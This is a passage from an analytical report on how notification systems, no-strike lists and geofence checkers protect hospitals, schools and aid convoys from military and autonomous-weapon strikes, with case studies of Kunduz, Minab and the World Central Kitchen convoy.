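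OCHA had notified the whole Nayrab camp as well as the UN buildings inside it, although an armed group had a strong presence there. The Board recommended notifying only specific sites within a camp. An army that finds fighters inside a notified area has a reason to dismiss the entire entry, but it would have to justify separately an attack on a school that had its own entry.

The inquiry had serious limits. UN News (2020) reports that the Board visited none of the sites, because the Syrian government did not respond to its requests, and that it made no legal findings. The Board relied on witnesses, satellite images and information from other organisations. Even where it called responsibility "highly probable", it judged the evidence too weak for a conclusive finding. It set aside a seventh attack, on a hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. The summary never names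 Russia as an attacker, and Russia denied that its aircraft had targeted civilian sites. Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* describes wide criticism of the Board for not holding Russia responsible for some of the attacks despite strong evidence. The inquiry also covered only six selected attacks, so it cannot show how many listed hospitals the parties spared.

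On 23 June 2020, eleven weeks after the summary appeared, Russia told the UN that it was leaving the system. Sputnik's *Moscow Exited UN Syria Deconfliction Mechanism Because Terrorists Used It* (2020) quotes its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, as saying that Russian investigations had repeatedly found terrorist headquarters at listed sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Quits UN System on Syria Hospitals, Aid* reports the UN's reply that all the parties were still bound by the law of war. The withdrawal therefore did not change the parties' legal duties, but it removed the only route for notifying the Syrian government, unless OCHA had by then begun to notify Damascus itself, as the Board had recommended.

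### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three vehicles belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, during an aid delivery that it had coordinated with the Israeli military. The strikes killed four of the charity's workers and three British security staff. Israel's prime minister accepted responsibility the next day, according to DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). The Australian government commissioned that review after the death of one of its citizens, Zomi Frankcom, in the strikes.

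Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, carried out the review and blamed serious failures to follow Israeli military procedures, mistaken identification and errors in decision-making. ABC News' *Australian inquiry blames Israeli military failings for fatal drone attack* reports that the Israeli forces had probably mistaken the convoy's armed guards for Hamas fighters.

All of these failures happen within the military, after an aid organisation has given notice. The people who ordered the strikes either did not know that these three vehicles carried aid workers or gave more weight to what they believed they were seeing. The markings on the vehicles' roofs did not correct the mistake because the drone crew did not see them in the dark. At night such crews rely largely on cameras that show heat, and a painted logo is at nearly the same temperature as the metal around it.

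An autonomous weapon could have done better or worse, depending on whether technicians had loaded the three vehicles' route and times as a limit. With that limit, detecting a gun would not have caused the software to override it. Without it, a target profile built around armed men in vehicles would have matched the convoy. A notification should therefore state whether a convoy has armed guards and which vehicles they are in, because unexpected guards look like a reason to attack.

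The Israeli military called the strikes a "grave mistake", according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Special Adviser report on Israel's response to the IDF strikes* (2024). The military reprimanded three commanders. BBC's *IDF failures led to aid workers' deaths* reported that, when the review came out, Israel was still deciding who else should be held accountable.

### Counting drone attacks on aid

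Most of the figures on drones and aid come from the research group Insecurity Insight. Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025) gives Insecurity Insight's counts up to 2024. Jon Novakovic, head of the Global Interagency Security Forum (GISF), a network concerned with aid workers' security, gives a growth rate for 2025 in the Lowy Institute's *Drones are breaking the deal that once kept aid workers safe*. *World Humanitarian Day* (2026), by INEW, a campaign against explosive weapons in towns, gives the figures on drones' share of attacks.

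| Period | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year until 2022 | Fewer than 10 | Drone incidents affecting aid or health care | Just Security |
| 2023 | 84 | The same | Just Security |
| 2024 | 308 | The same | Just Security |
| 2025 | Up 150 percent | Drone incidents affecting humanitarian operations | Lowy Institute |
| 2025 | 17 percent | Share of incidents killing or injuring aid workers in which someone used an armed drone | INEW |
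| 2026, to August | 43 percent | The same | INEW |

Incidents affecting aid or health care grew 3.7-fold between 2023 and 2024, but this does not show that drone operators have begun to single out aid workers. Just Security reports that drone attacks of all kinds in conflicts grew 4.4-fold over the same period, from about 4,500 to 19,700. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different databases, but it fits the simpler explanation that aid workers are in places where far more drones now fly.

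Novakovic links drone incidents to the deaths of at least 159 aid workers, apparently in 2025, but INEW cites at least 108 killed that year by explosive weapons of every kind, which should include nearly all drone strikes. The two figures must rest on different definitions or periods. The Humanitarian Outcomes database, the usual source for attacks on aid workers, cannot be used to explain the difference because it groups drones with aircraft under "aerial bombardment".

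None of these figures separates notified sites and movements from unnotified ones, so they cannot show whether notification works. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of notified convoys that arrived safely. The figures also do not distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones, or mistakes from deliberate attacks. GISF's *How drones are reshaping humanitarian space* says that many incidents go unreported, and treats the numbers as a guide to the trend rather than to current danger.

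### When there is nobody to notify

Notifying a party requires a contact within it. In Syria, OCHA had named contacts in the coalition, Russian and Turkish forces, but none in the opposition groups. Cheap drones now let many more people carry out air strikes. GISF points out that a small group can buy one off the shelf for a few hundred dollars. Drones have also moved decisions about strikes down the chain of command, away from central oversight and formal targeting procedures. A headquarters may add a clinic's coordinates to its no-strike list, but a squad with its own drones may never see that list.

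Often nobody knows who launched a drone strike. Novakovic writes that when an armed group shot at their vehicles, aid organisations used to go to the group, ask what had gone wrong and clear up the misunderstanding. After a drone strike, they may not know whether to go to the government or the rebels, since several sides use the same models. Just Security gives the example of Somalia, where two decades ago a strike could confidently be traced to the United States. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the Somali army, Islamic State and al-Shabaab now all use drones there. An aid organisation could try to notify all of them of its clinics' locations, but some of them may want to attack the clinics.

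Private contractors pose a different problem, because aid organisations may know who they are but not what procedures they follow. The Haitian government hired a company, Vectus Global, to help fight gangs, and it carried out 141 armed drone strikes between March 2025 and January 2026. The strikes killed more than 1,200 people, at least 60 of them civilians, including 17 children, according to GISF. The company operated outside the national police's normal oversight and under no published rules of engagement. Aid organisations cannot assume that such a company keeps a no-strike list or employs a legal adviser they can reach. The government that hires it could require both in the contract, which makes that government the obvious first contact for an aid organisation.

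### Whether to share a location

GISF's *Drone guidance*, issued in 2026, tells aid organisations to keep talking to the authorities where they can but not to rely on it: "Deconfliction does not guarantee protection." It warns that information may spread beyond its intended recipients, that some armed actors cannot be reached, and that contact may lower the danger from one party while making the organisation more visible to another. It also advises against sharing real-time movements unnecessarily.

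Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, argues for fixing the notification system in *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (2022). He points out that armies which say they respect the law still hit hospitals, as the United States did when it struck an MSF hospital in Afghanistan. The notification systems they depend on are slow and use incompatible formats. In 2020 USAID, then the American government's aid agency, began work on a replacement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The prototype lets aid organisations update their own entries, choose who receives them and ask for confirmation of receipt. It keeps the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

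One of Lewis's own examples shows how little better forms and faster updates might achieve. In December 2015, the Saudi-led coalition bombed an MSF clinic in Taiz, Yemen. The clinic was on the coalition's no-strike list and had a logo on its roof. MSF had shared its coordinates, and telephoned its Saudi contact while bombs were falling on the neighbourhood. The coalition already had the information that better forms and faster updates would have provided.

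The prototype's records would have been more valuable in Syria, where a receipt from the government would have shown whether it had the coordinates when its aircraft struck. The Board could not determine this. But such a record also gives a party that expects to be accused a reason to acknowledge nothing or to leave a voluntary system. Receipts will therefore work best with armies that want to avoid hitting hospitals and need help doing so.

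The decision to notify therefore depends on the recipient. Suppose notifying an army cuts a clinic's yearly risk of a mistaken strike from 4 percent to 2 percent. If it also raises the yearly risk of a deliberate strike by more than two percentage points, the clinic should not notify that army. These numbers are invented. The real ones are not available, and Bebbington and colleagues list measures of whether notification works among the improvements still needed.

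Most hospitals gain more than they risk by sharing their location. Hundreds of patients know where a hospital is, and a hostile army with surveillance drones can find it without OCHA's help, so secrecy does little to protect it. Convoys face more risk from sharing, because an attacker may not otherwise know when they will be on a particular road. Their organisers should give the route and times only to parties that are able to strike the convoy and likely to use the information to avoid doing so, and no earlier than those parties need it.

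Autonomous weapons make it riskier both to report a site's location and to withhold it. A clinic that does not report its location is in more danger when no pilot takes a last look at the target. But a hostile army could take the coordinates that a careful army loads as places to avoid and use them, without any conversion, as a list of targets. An aid organisation planning a convoy should also ask how late a change can still reach weapons that are already in the air. If no change can reach them, the convoy should not set out until they have landed or run out of fuel.

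## Keeping the no-strike list correct and getting it to the weapon

An aid organisation's message protects a hospital only once someone has added the hospital to the no-strike list and the updated list has reached the crew or weapon about to fire.

### How the American list works

The United States has the best-documented procedure. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), each regional command keeps its own list. The command's top general approves the list, and a no-strike coordinator should manage it. The entries come from a central database in which every facility has a code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49640 for a nursery school. A coordinator starts a list by pulling every record in a country that has a protected code. The same database also holds military facilities, so a wrong code can leave a school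 off the no-strike list and make it look like a target.

The instruction sorts protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, covers medical facilities, schools, places of worship, museums, embassies, refugee camps, prisons and the property of aid organisations, as well as dams and plants whose destruction could flood or poison the surrounding area. Category II covers homes, markets, stadiums, food stores and most public utilities. Category I normally forms the core of the list, so a home may not be on it.

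Allies, other government departments and outside organisations can propose additions to the list by email, phone or fax, or in person. Analysts then check the site's position and function, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) looks for common database errors, such as two names for one building or coordinates that mark the centre of a city. If a site is in danger, the command may list it before anyone has verified it.

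Removing an entry is harder than adding one. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate can change a site's status, and staff must record the time and the reason. They keep the old protected code and add a second, "hostile" one beside it. If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, they can delete the protected record. Soldiers under fire from a listed building may shoot back without following these steps, and a commander with confirmed intelligence of military use and no time to wait may also attack without them. It makes sense for removal to be harder, because wrongly removing a clinic may get its patients killed, while wrongly listing a warehouse as a clinic only spares one target.

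Planners must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. The command also has to compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes. Separately, planners estimate the harm to anything near the target, using images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander allows it. According to a footnote, this limit sets no standard for refreshing the database, so an army could have a recent image of a place while its description of what the place is was ten years old.

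Commands also keep a restricted target list of lawful military targets that they have chosen to spare or to attack only in certain ways. An army might spare a radio mast, for example, so that it can keep listening to the enemy's messages. The instruction requires commands to keep this list separate from the no-strike list. That separation would matter even more in software, because commanders routinely lift restrictions on military targets. If a program stored both kinds of entry as "ask first", it could lead them to treat a hospital the same way.

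### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

In late September 2015 the Taliban seized most of Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan where MSF ran a trauma hospital. On 29 September MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and NATO recipients. In his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015) confirmed that his headquarters, which commanded both forces, received the coordinates and passed them down. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the regional command, reported in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* that staff had also entered the position correctly in the no-strike database. Four days after MSF's message, an American AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour.

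The no-strike list could have reached the gunship at three points. Staff loaded the special forces' plan for retaking the city onto the aircraft's computers without the list, which investigators said was "available but not considered" (The Washington Times, 2016). The gunship then took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so the crew missed their briefing and left without the list. Someone emailed it to them in flight, but the aircraft's data link had failed. The crew could still have taken the coordinates by voice, but PBS reported that the sender never checked that the email had arrived.

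The crew's intended target was a building held by insurgents about 400 metres from the hospital. The ground team gave them its correct coordinates, but the crew had moved to an orbit about eight miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and their sensors were less accurate at that distance. The coordinates led them to an empty field, so they looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had been given, and found the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the right building and one sensor operator had it on his screen, but the crew kept relying on the description.

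*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) reports that the aircrew circled for more than an hour, saw no hostile activity and repeatedly asked the ground team for confirmation. The fire control officer talked of attacking only the nine people walking around outside, because he saw no threat from the buildings. The controller on the ground, who could not see the hospital, insisted that they attack the whole compound.

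One minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's position, which was the hospital's, to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the hospital's coordinates and access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. In his statement, Campbell blamed the failed data link, a belief that the troops urgently needed support, and the lack of a single system for vetting proposed targets against the list. A short program could have compared the coordinates with the list in less than a second.

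The firing began at 2:08 a.m. MSF staff reached American officers by phone about 11 minutes later, but the message had no effect until 2:37 or 2:38, and the two official accounts differ on what happened then. Campbell said the gunship had already stopped firing when his officers realized the mistake. CENTCOM said the ground commander halted the attack. KPBS (2016) reported that MSF maintains the attack lasted more than an hour. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the figure to 42. The military disciplined personnel but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

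After the Kunduz strike, CENTCOM (2016) announced that aircraft would take off with the no-strike database already on board, so that crews would depend less on messages in flight. That fixes the delivery failure, but the list starts to go out of date as soon as it is loaded.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from at least 165 to at least 175, most of them schoolgirls. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images studied by Human Rights Watch (2026) show that a wall went up between the school and the base in 2016, and that the school had its own entrance without a security post. Videos filmed after the strike show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and a volleyball net.

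The evidence that the United States was responsible comes from press reports about an investigation the Pentagon has not released, though the reports agree. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. A US official confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the American military. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame.

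Later reports are more damaging and rest on anonymous sources. In July, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets included warnings to re-verify intelligence that was years out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A later CNN story, republished by KEYT, adds that gaps in the targeting database appear to have contributed directly to the mistake. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the military had ignored an analyst's concerns, and why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. Lawmakers told CNN that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold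 the report until at least after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

If these reports are right, the no-strike procedure failed at a different step at Minab than at Kunduz. Comparing the target list with the no-strike list finds a conflict only when the protected place is on the no-strike list, and no published account establishes that the school was. A record that still described the school as part of the base, which it no longer was, would have passed the check. The 2015 instruction addresses a similar case by requiring staff to give even a protected building on a military site its own record and to assume that it is in protected use unless they confirm otherwise.

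Officials have called the strike a human error and denied that technology caused it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele disputes this distinction between human and technological error. American officials confirmed that AI helped analysts process intelligence and identify potential targets in the campaign, which reportedly hit nearly 2,000 targets in four days. The military's Maven Smart System, which searches satellite and surveillance data, reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Gbele argues that such systems can quickly pass an outdated record through the whole targeting process, and that the people who approve the result tend to trust it too much. Gbele leaves open whether Maven played any part in selecting the school.

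Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that asking whether AI was involved distracts from a bad decision process. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof accepts that AI can multiply errors but holds that whether anyone catches them depends on institutions.

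The evidence favours Crootof on the origin of the mistake. The record was wrong long before the campaign, and if CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning that people overrode. Gbele's argument is stronger on pace. Two thousand targets in four days is about one every three minutes, day and night. Staff who receive targets that fast, from whatever source, are strongly tempted to skip the slow step of rechecking each one. But rechecking was feasible. Journalists identified the school from public sources alone, and Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that relying on the outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

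### How quickly a list goes wrong

Clinics close, schools move into empty offices and displaced families set up camps. Suppose that a no-strike list has 10,000 entries, that 2 percent of them change each month, and that the army updates it every quarter. Then 200 entries go wrong each month. The list is correct on the day of the update and has about 600 wrong entries three months later, just before the next one. On average about 300 are wrong. (The exact peak is slightly lower, since some entries change twice.)

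Getting the list to the weapon takes time as well. If a drone sits in a store with a list that is already a month old, it has another 200 wrong entries at every point in the cycle. The average number of wrong entries is therefore the monthly changes multiplied by the delivery delay plus half the update interval, both in months:

| Army updates the list | Average wrong, no delay | Just before an update, no delay | Average wrong, one month's delay |
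|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| Every month | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Every week | 23 | 46 | 223 |
| Every day | 3 | 7 | 203 |

An army that updates its no-strike list daily instead of weekly gains almost nothing if its weapons still carry last month's copy. It would do better to load the current list onto each weapon on the day of launch.

The calculation also assumes that each update finds every change, which the Minab record suggests is far too optimistic. If updates miss one change in ten, 20 wrong entries a month stay wrong indefinitely. After 15 months there are 300 of them, as many as the quarterly cycle produces on average. Updating more often will not remove them, so someone has to search for them.

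The rates are invented, and real ones surely vary. They may be far below 2 percent a month in a quiet province and far above it in a city under bombardment. The calculation also omits new, unlisted clinics, because the 10,000 entries cover only places the army already knows about.

### Using AI to find missing and stale entries

The Pentagon's 2022 plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk to civilians, and maintaining the no-strike list is an obvious use. Software could compare new satellite images with old ones and flag any listed site that has changed. It could also search images, public maps and aid organisations' data for hospitals and schools missing from the list. The same search could check the target list for targets that appear to be something else, such as a barracks with a playground.

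Its value depends on how many flags are false. On the list above, with 200 changed entries and 9,800 unchanged ones after a month, a program that catches 90 percent of the changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the unchanged entries would produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones. Analysts would have 670 entries to check instead of 10,000, but nearly three in four flags would be wrong and 20 real changes would go unflagged.

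Searching for unlisted sites is harder because they are rarer. In a city of 200,000 buildings with 50 unlisted clinics, a program that found 45 of the clinics and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other buildings would flag about 2,000 buildings that aren't clinics. An army could list every flagged building provisionally, as the 2015 instruction allows for unverified sites at risk, but commanders who kept finding ordinary houses on the list would soon stop trusting it. A sensible compromise is to let software add provisional entries with an expiry date, which analysts confirm or drop, but never let it remove an entry, because a wrong removal is the more dangerous error and the one an enemy or a hurried commander would most like to automate.

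Checking targets looks more promising than either. There are far fewer targets than buildings, each is about to be attacked, and a false alarm takes an analyst only a few minutes to clear. But the warnings reported at Minab already did a cruder version of this by flagging old data, and commanders bypassed them. Better detection would not have helped, but it might have helped to require a named person to look at a recent image and sign for any target with an unresolved warning before it could go forward. Armies will object, correctly, that this would slow a campaign when speed matters most, but a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years can usually wait an hour.

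Linking aid organisations' data directly to targeting systems would remove the delays and typing errors of emailing and retyping coordinates. Under the 2015 instruction, anyone without access to the database must send the details to a coordinator, who enters them by hand. A direct link would matter most for moving convoys and newly opened clinics. But an enemy could register an ammunition store as a clinic, and a false or mistyped entry would spread to every weapon before a person had looked at it. The most serious difficulty is that the other side may see an aid organisation whose computers feed one army's targeting system as part of that army, which endangers its staff whatever the data contain. A one-way feed of site locations, published to all parties at once, would avoid some of these problems, but only for organisations willing to tell everyone where they are.

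These tools cannot prevent the many mistakes that don't involve fixed sites. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm. A correct list can prevent some of those cases, as it should have at Kunduz, but it cannot help a weapon recognize that a man on a motorcycle is a farmer.

### What autonomy would close and what it would widen

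Autonomy could close the gap that mattered most at Kunduz. Engineers can build a weapon that will not arm unless it holds a no-strike list less than, say, 24 hours old, and that compares its aim point with the list before every strike. Such a check does not depend on a rested crew, a completed briefing or an officer at Bagram recognising a string of digits. The gunship had a correct entry waiting for it in the database, and by the time the crew fired, they also had the hospital's correct position. An automatic comparison of the two would have stopped the strike. (It would have been less reliable an hour earlier, when the aircraft's sensors were hundreds of metres out, which is a problem for the software that turns an entry into a limit.)

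The emergency launch is a harder case because a commander whose soldiers are under fire will want to override any lock that keeps the aircraft on the ground. The gunship left early for this reason. If the army allows overrides, hurried missions will again fly without the list. It would be better to keep the list loaded on every weapon at all times, so that commanders don't have to choose between loading it and reaching the soldiers quickly.

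None of this would have saved the school in Minab if it was missing from the list. The missile that hit it was a Tomahawk, which was not an autonomous weapon because people had selected its target. But as with an autonomous weapon, nobody checked the site, with its football pitch, just before the strike. An autonomous weapon searching for tanks might well have ignored the school, which does not match a tank's profile. One sent against buildings at stored coordinates would have made the same mistake, and a fleet using the same file would repeat every error in it.

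The crew at Kunduz had doubts but still attacked the hospital, so a final human check protects less than its defenders often assume. But those doubts were the only part of the system based on the building itself rather than on what people had said about it. A weapon without a crew needs a substitute, such as a rule that it must refer a target to a person when its camera view doesn't match the stored description.

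Autonomous weapons would also make a telephone call less useful for stopping an attack. MSF's staff reached American officers after 11 minutes, and by the official account the gunship kept firing for nearly 20 minutes more. A loitering munition destroys itself in a single strike, so a call prompted by that strike would come too late to stop it. The call could still protect the next building if headquarters can work out which weapons are in the air and send them a corrected list before they reach it.

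## Encoding zones and lists as limits on where a weapon may strike

A no-strike list aboard a weapon protects people only if software checks each proposed strike against it and blocks the ones that conflict. The geometry is fairly simple, but the software's reliance on the weapon's own estimate of its position is a harder problem, because in wartime that estimate can be wrong by more than the width of a hospital.

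### From a list entry to a boundary

The entry for the hospital near the front line might contain a name, a function code and one pair of coordinates. A single point has no area, so technicians replace it with a polygon, a closed chain of straight edges around the hospital's grounds. They add start and end dates for the entry and a buffer, a strip outside the polygon where the weapon also may not strike. A circle would be simpler, since the program would only have to measure the distance to its centre, but *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes that a circle can lie well away from the real edges of an irregular site.

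A program can test whether a point lies inside a polygon by drawing a ray, a straight line outwards from the point, and counting the edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. From the courtyard of a square hospital, a ray heading east crosses only the eastern edge. From the street to the west, the same ray crosses the western edge and then the eastern one, so the street is outside. The program then measures the distance from the point to the nearest edge and blocks the strike if that distance is smaller than the buffer.

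The program could check the weapon's position or the target's. Most civil geofences control where a drone flies, but an armed drone outside the boundary can still fire a missile across it. A limit on strikes therefore needs the target's position, which the weapon calculates from its own position and the direction and distance to the target. A one-degree error in direction shifts the calculated position by 17 metres at a range of one kilometre, and by about 225 metres at eight miles, the distance from which the Kunduz gunship's sensors pointed to an empty field.

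### The checks before a strike

A weapon built to respect the list could run its checks in this order:

1. **List.** Confirm that the list is genuine and recent enough. Otherwise the weapon does not arm.
2. **Own position.** Compare the navigation sources and estimate how large the error could be.
3. **Target position.** Calculate where the target is, adding the error of the sensor that found it.
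4. **Boundaries.** Compare that position with every entry that will be in force at the moment of impact, using a buffer suited to the weapon's speed, position error and warhead.
5. **Target profile.** Let a match count only if no entry blocks the strike.
6. **Repetition.** Run checks 2 to 4 again until the last moment at which the weapon can still turn away.

The fourth check uses the time of impact because a weapon launched at 05:55 on a ten-minute flight will arrive after a zone that starts at 06:00 has taken effect.

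If any check fails or gives no result, the weapon should not strike. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a NASA geofencing device for civil drones that follows this rule. The device starts in a "violation" state, which prevents take-off, and changes to "compliant" only once it has enough evidence that the drone is where it is allowed to be. Programmers can easily break this rule by mistake. An example geofence program in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) calculates the aircraft's position only when a condition on the GPS data holds. If a weapon used such a program and its designers treated a missing result as permission to strike, losing the satellite signal would disable the geofence.

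### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an early design for such a check in the late 2000s with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It holds prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and any one that applies blocks the attack. Even if none applies, the weapon may fire only when the rules of engagement require it to. The governor then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm.

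The team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital, and found one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

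In these scenarios, the team treated the hardest parts as solved. It explicitly assumed that the drone could accurately tell targets from civilians, and the simulated map already contained the cemetery and the hospital. A prohibition took effect only when the evidence placed a protected site near the target, so a hospital missing from the map would not have triggered one.

The hospital rule also considered damage to the building, while a separate calculation estimated casualties. In the team's hypothetical figures, a 500-pound bomb could damage structures up to 500 feet away and harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A strike could therefore satisfy the hospital rule and still kill patients outside the building, so a buffer around a hospital should use the larger radius.

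Besides forbidding strikes, the governor also selected weapons and weighed expected casualties against the target's military importance, which requires judgements much harder to verify than a boundary. Protecting listed sites requires only its ability to block strikes.

### A separate checker or a trained system

Engineers could train the targeting software itself to avoid hospitals, using many examples, instead of adding a checker. This might work well in tests, but showing that it worked everywhere else would be much harder.

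A checker that can only forbid strikes cannot add any to those the targeting software proposes. If the checker works and its list and positions are correct, the hospital is safe however badly the targeting software performs. Engineers can therefore concentrate on one small program. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues call this a simplex architecture in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. In this design, a very simple system constrains a complex one that would be too costly to certify.

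A learned system offers no such shortcut, because the part that avoids hospitals is mixed up with everything else it has learned. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) concludes that limits on an autonomous system's task, area and operating time make its effects more predictable, while machine learning makes its workings less predictable. Users often cannot find out how such a system reached a result. A separate checker is also easier to maintain, because adding a new clinic takes one entry instead of another round of training and testing. After a mistaken strike, investigators can rerun the check to find out which input was wrong.

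Flight tests show that a checker can enforce a boundary even when the operator tries to cross it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a safety program on a modified F-16 fighter and told the pilot to fly at a geofence. The program continually predicts whether the aircraft could still turn away in time. As the margin shrinks, it gives less weight to the pilot's commands and more to a safe turn. In September 2024 the aircraft stayed within the geofence in every test, including when the pilot rolled hard towards it. The same program could supervise an AI pilot. But its mathematical guarantee depends on a simplified model of the aircraft that leaves out wind, and the pilot could still take back control. The program also limited only where the aircraft flew, and a weapon would need a similar limit on what it fires at.

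A learned system may recognise a clinic that nobody has listed. An army can use one alongside the checker, as long as the learned system can add refusals but never cancel the checker's.

The checker also needs its own hardware. Dill and Hayhurst's team points out that geofences on commercial drones usually share the autopilot's processor and sensors, so a single fault can disable both. Autopilots and radio links do fail. In 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington.

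### What NASA proved about Safeguard

NASA's device, Safeguard, is a small unit that attaches to a drone and has its own processor and navigation equipment. It surrounds each forbidden area with two boundaries. When the drone crosses the outer one, Safeguard warns the autopilot so that it can turn away. If the drone crosses the inner one, Safeguard ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. It sets the inner boundary by calculating how far the drone could travel after losing power, so the boundary moves outwards as the drone speeds up. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe flying it on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia. When they simulated an autopilot that ignored warnings, Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the forbidden area.

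Safeguard is the best civil example of a mathematically verified geofence, but the proof covers only part of the system:

| Part of the system | What the engineers established | What remained unproved or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Proofs that many core functions are correct, such as the test of whether a ray crosses an edge | A complete proof of the ray method |
| Program code | A close match with the proved design, which they checked by eye and with a large set of test polygons | Exact agreement, which is impossible because computers round numbers |
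| Boundary data | Procedures based on aviation standards to catch corrupted or outdated data | That the polygon surrounds the right place |
| Position | A better navigation unit than most drones carry | That the position is accurate enough |
| Stopping | A calculation from the drone's speed, weight and aerodynamics | That wind does not carry the drone further, and that the hardware works |

The proofs use numbers of unlimited precision, which computers must round. Rounding moves a point by far less than a millimetre, but if a ray passes almost exactly through a corner of the hospital, that error can make the program count two edges instead of one. The total then becomes even, and the program places the courtyard outside the hospital.

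In *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018) transform a program so that it returns a result only when rounding cannot have made it take the wrong branch, and otherwise returns a warning. They proved that this method catches every such error, though it also gives some false warnings, and applied it to PolyCARP, a related set of NASA geofencing algorithms. A weapon should treat each warning as a refusal of permission to strike. This would barely restrict an army, because the warnings arise mainly in a very thin strip along the edges of a zone.

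This proof assumes that the coordinates the program receives are exact. It therefore doesn't show that a navigation receiver supplied the right ones, or that the building inside the polygon is a hospital. At Minab, the record was wrong, and a program with no errors would still have applied it.

Safeguard ends a flight by cutting the motors, and this would also need to change for a weapon. Cutting the motors is acceptable over an empty field, but a falling drone with a live warhead could kill people in the street outside the hospital. The weapon would need to disarm itself first and, ideally, fly to a place its operators had chosen in advance.

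### How wide the buffer has to be

A simple rule for the width of the buffer is:

buffer = navigation error + distance covered while stopping + radius of effects

Suppose a small rotor-driven weapon flies at 20 metres a second, takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 20 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking (20² ÷ (2 × 5)), or 60 metres in total. These figures are invented, but a one-second delay is realistic for cheap equipment. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports a delay of 1,033 milliseconds in a low-cost geofence, nearly all of it because the GPS module updated only once a second.

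Suppose also that the warhead can injure people up to 50 metres away, and that the navigation error is 10 metres normally and 100 metres under jamming. The hospital's grounds are a square with sides of 200 metres.

| | Normal navigation | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | 10 m | 100 m |
| Distance covered while stopping | 60 m | 60 m |
| Radius of effects | 50 m | 50 m |
| **Buffer** | **120 m** | **210 m** |
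| Closed area, including the hospital | 0.18 km² | 0.35 km² |

The closed area consists of the square, a strip along each side and a quarter-circle at each corner, which together cover 200² + 4 × 200 × buffer + π × buffer² square metres. The hospital covers only 0.04 square kilometres, so even with good navigation most of the closed area lies outside its grounds.

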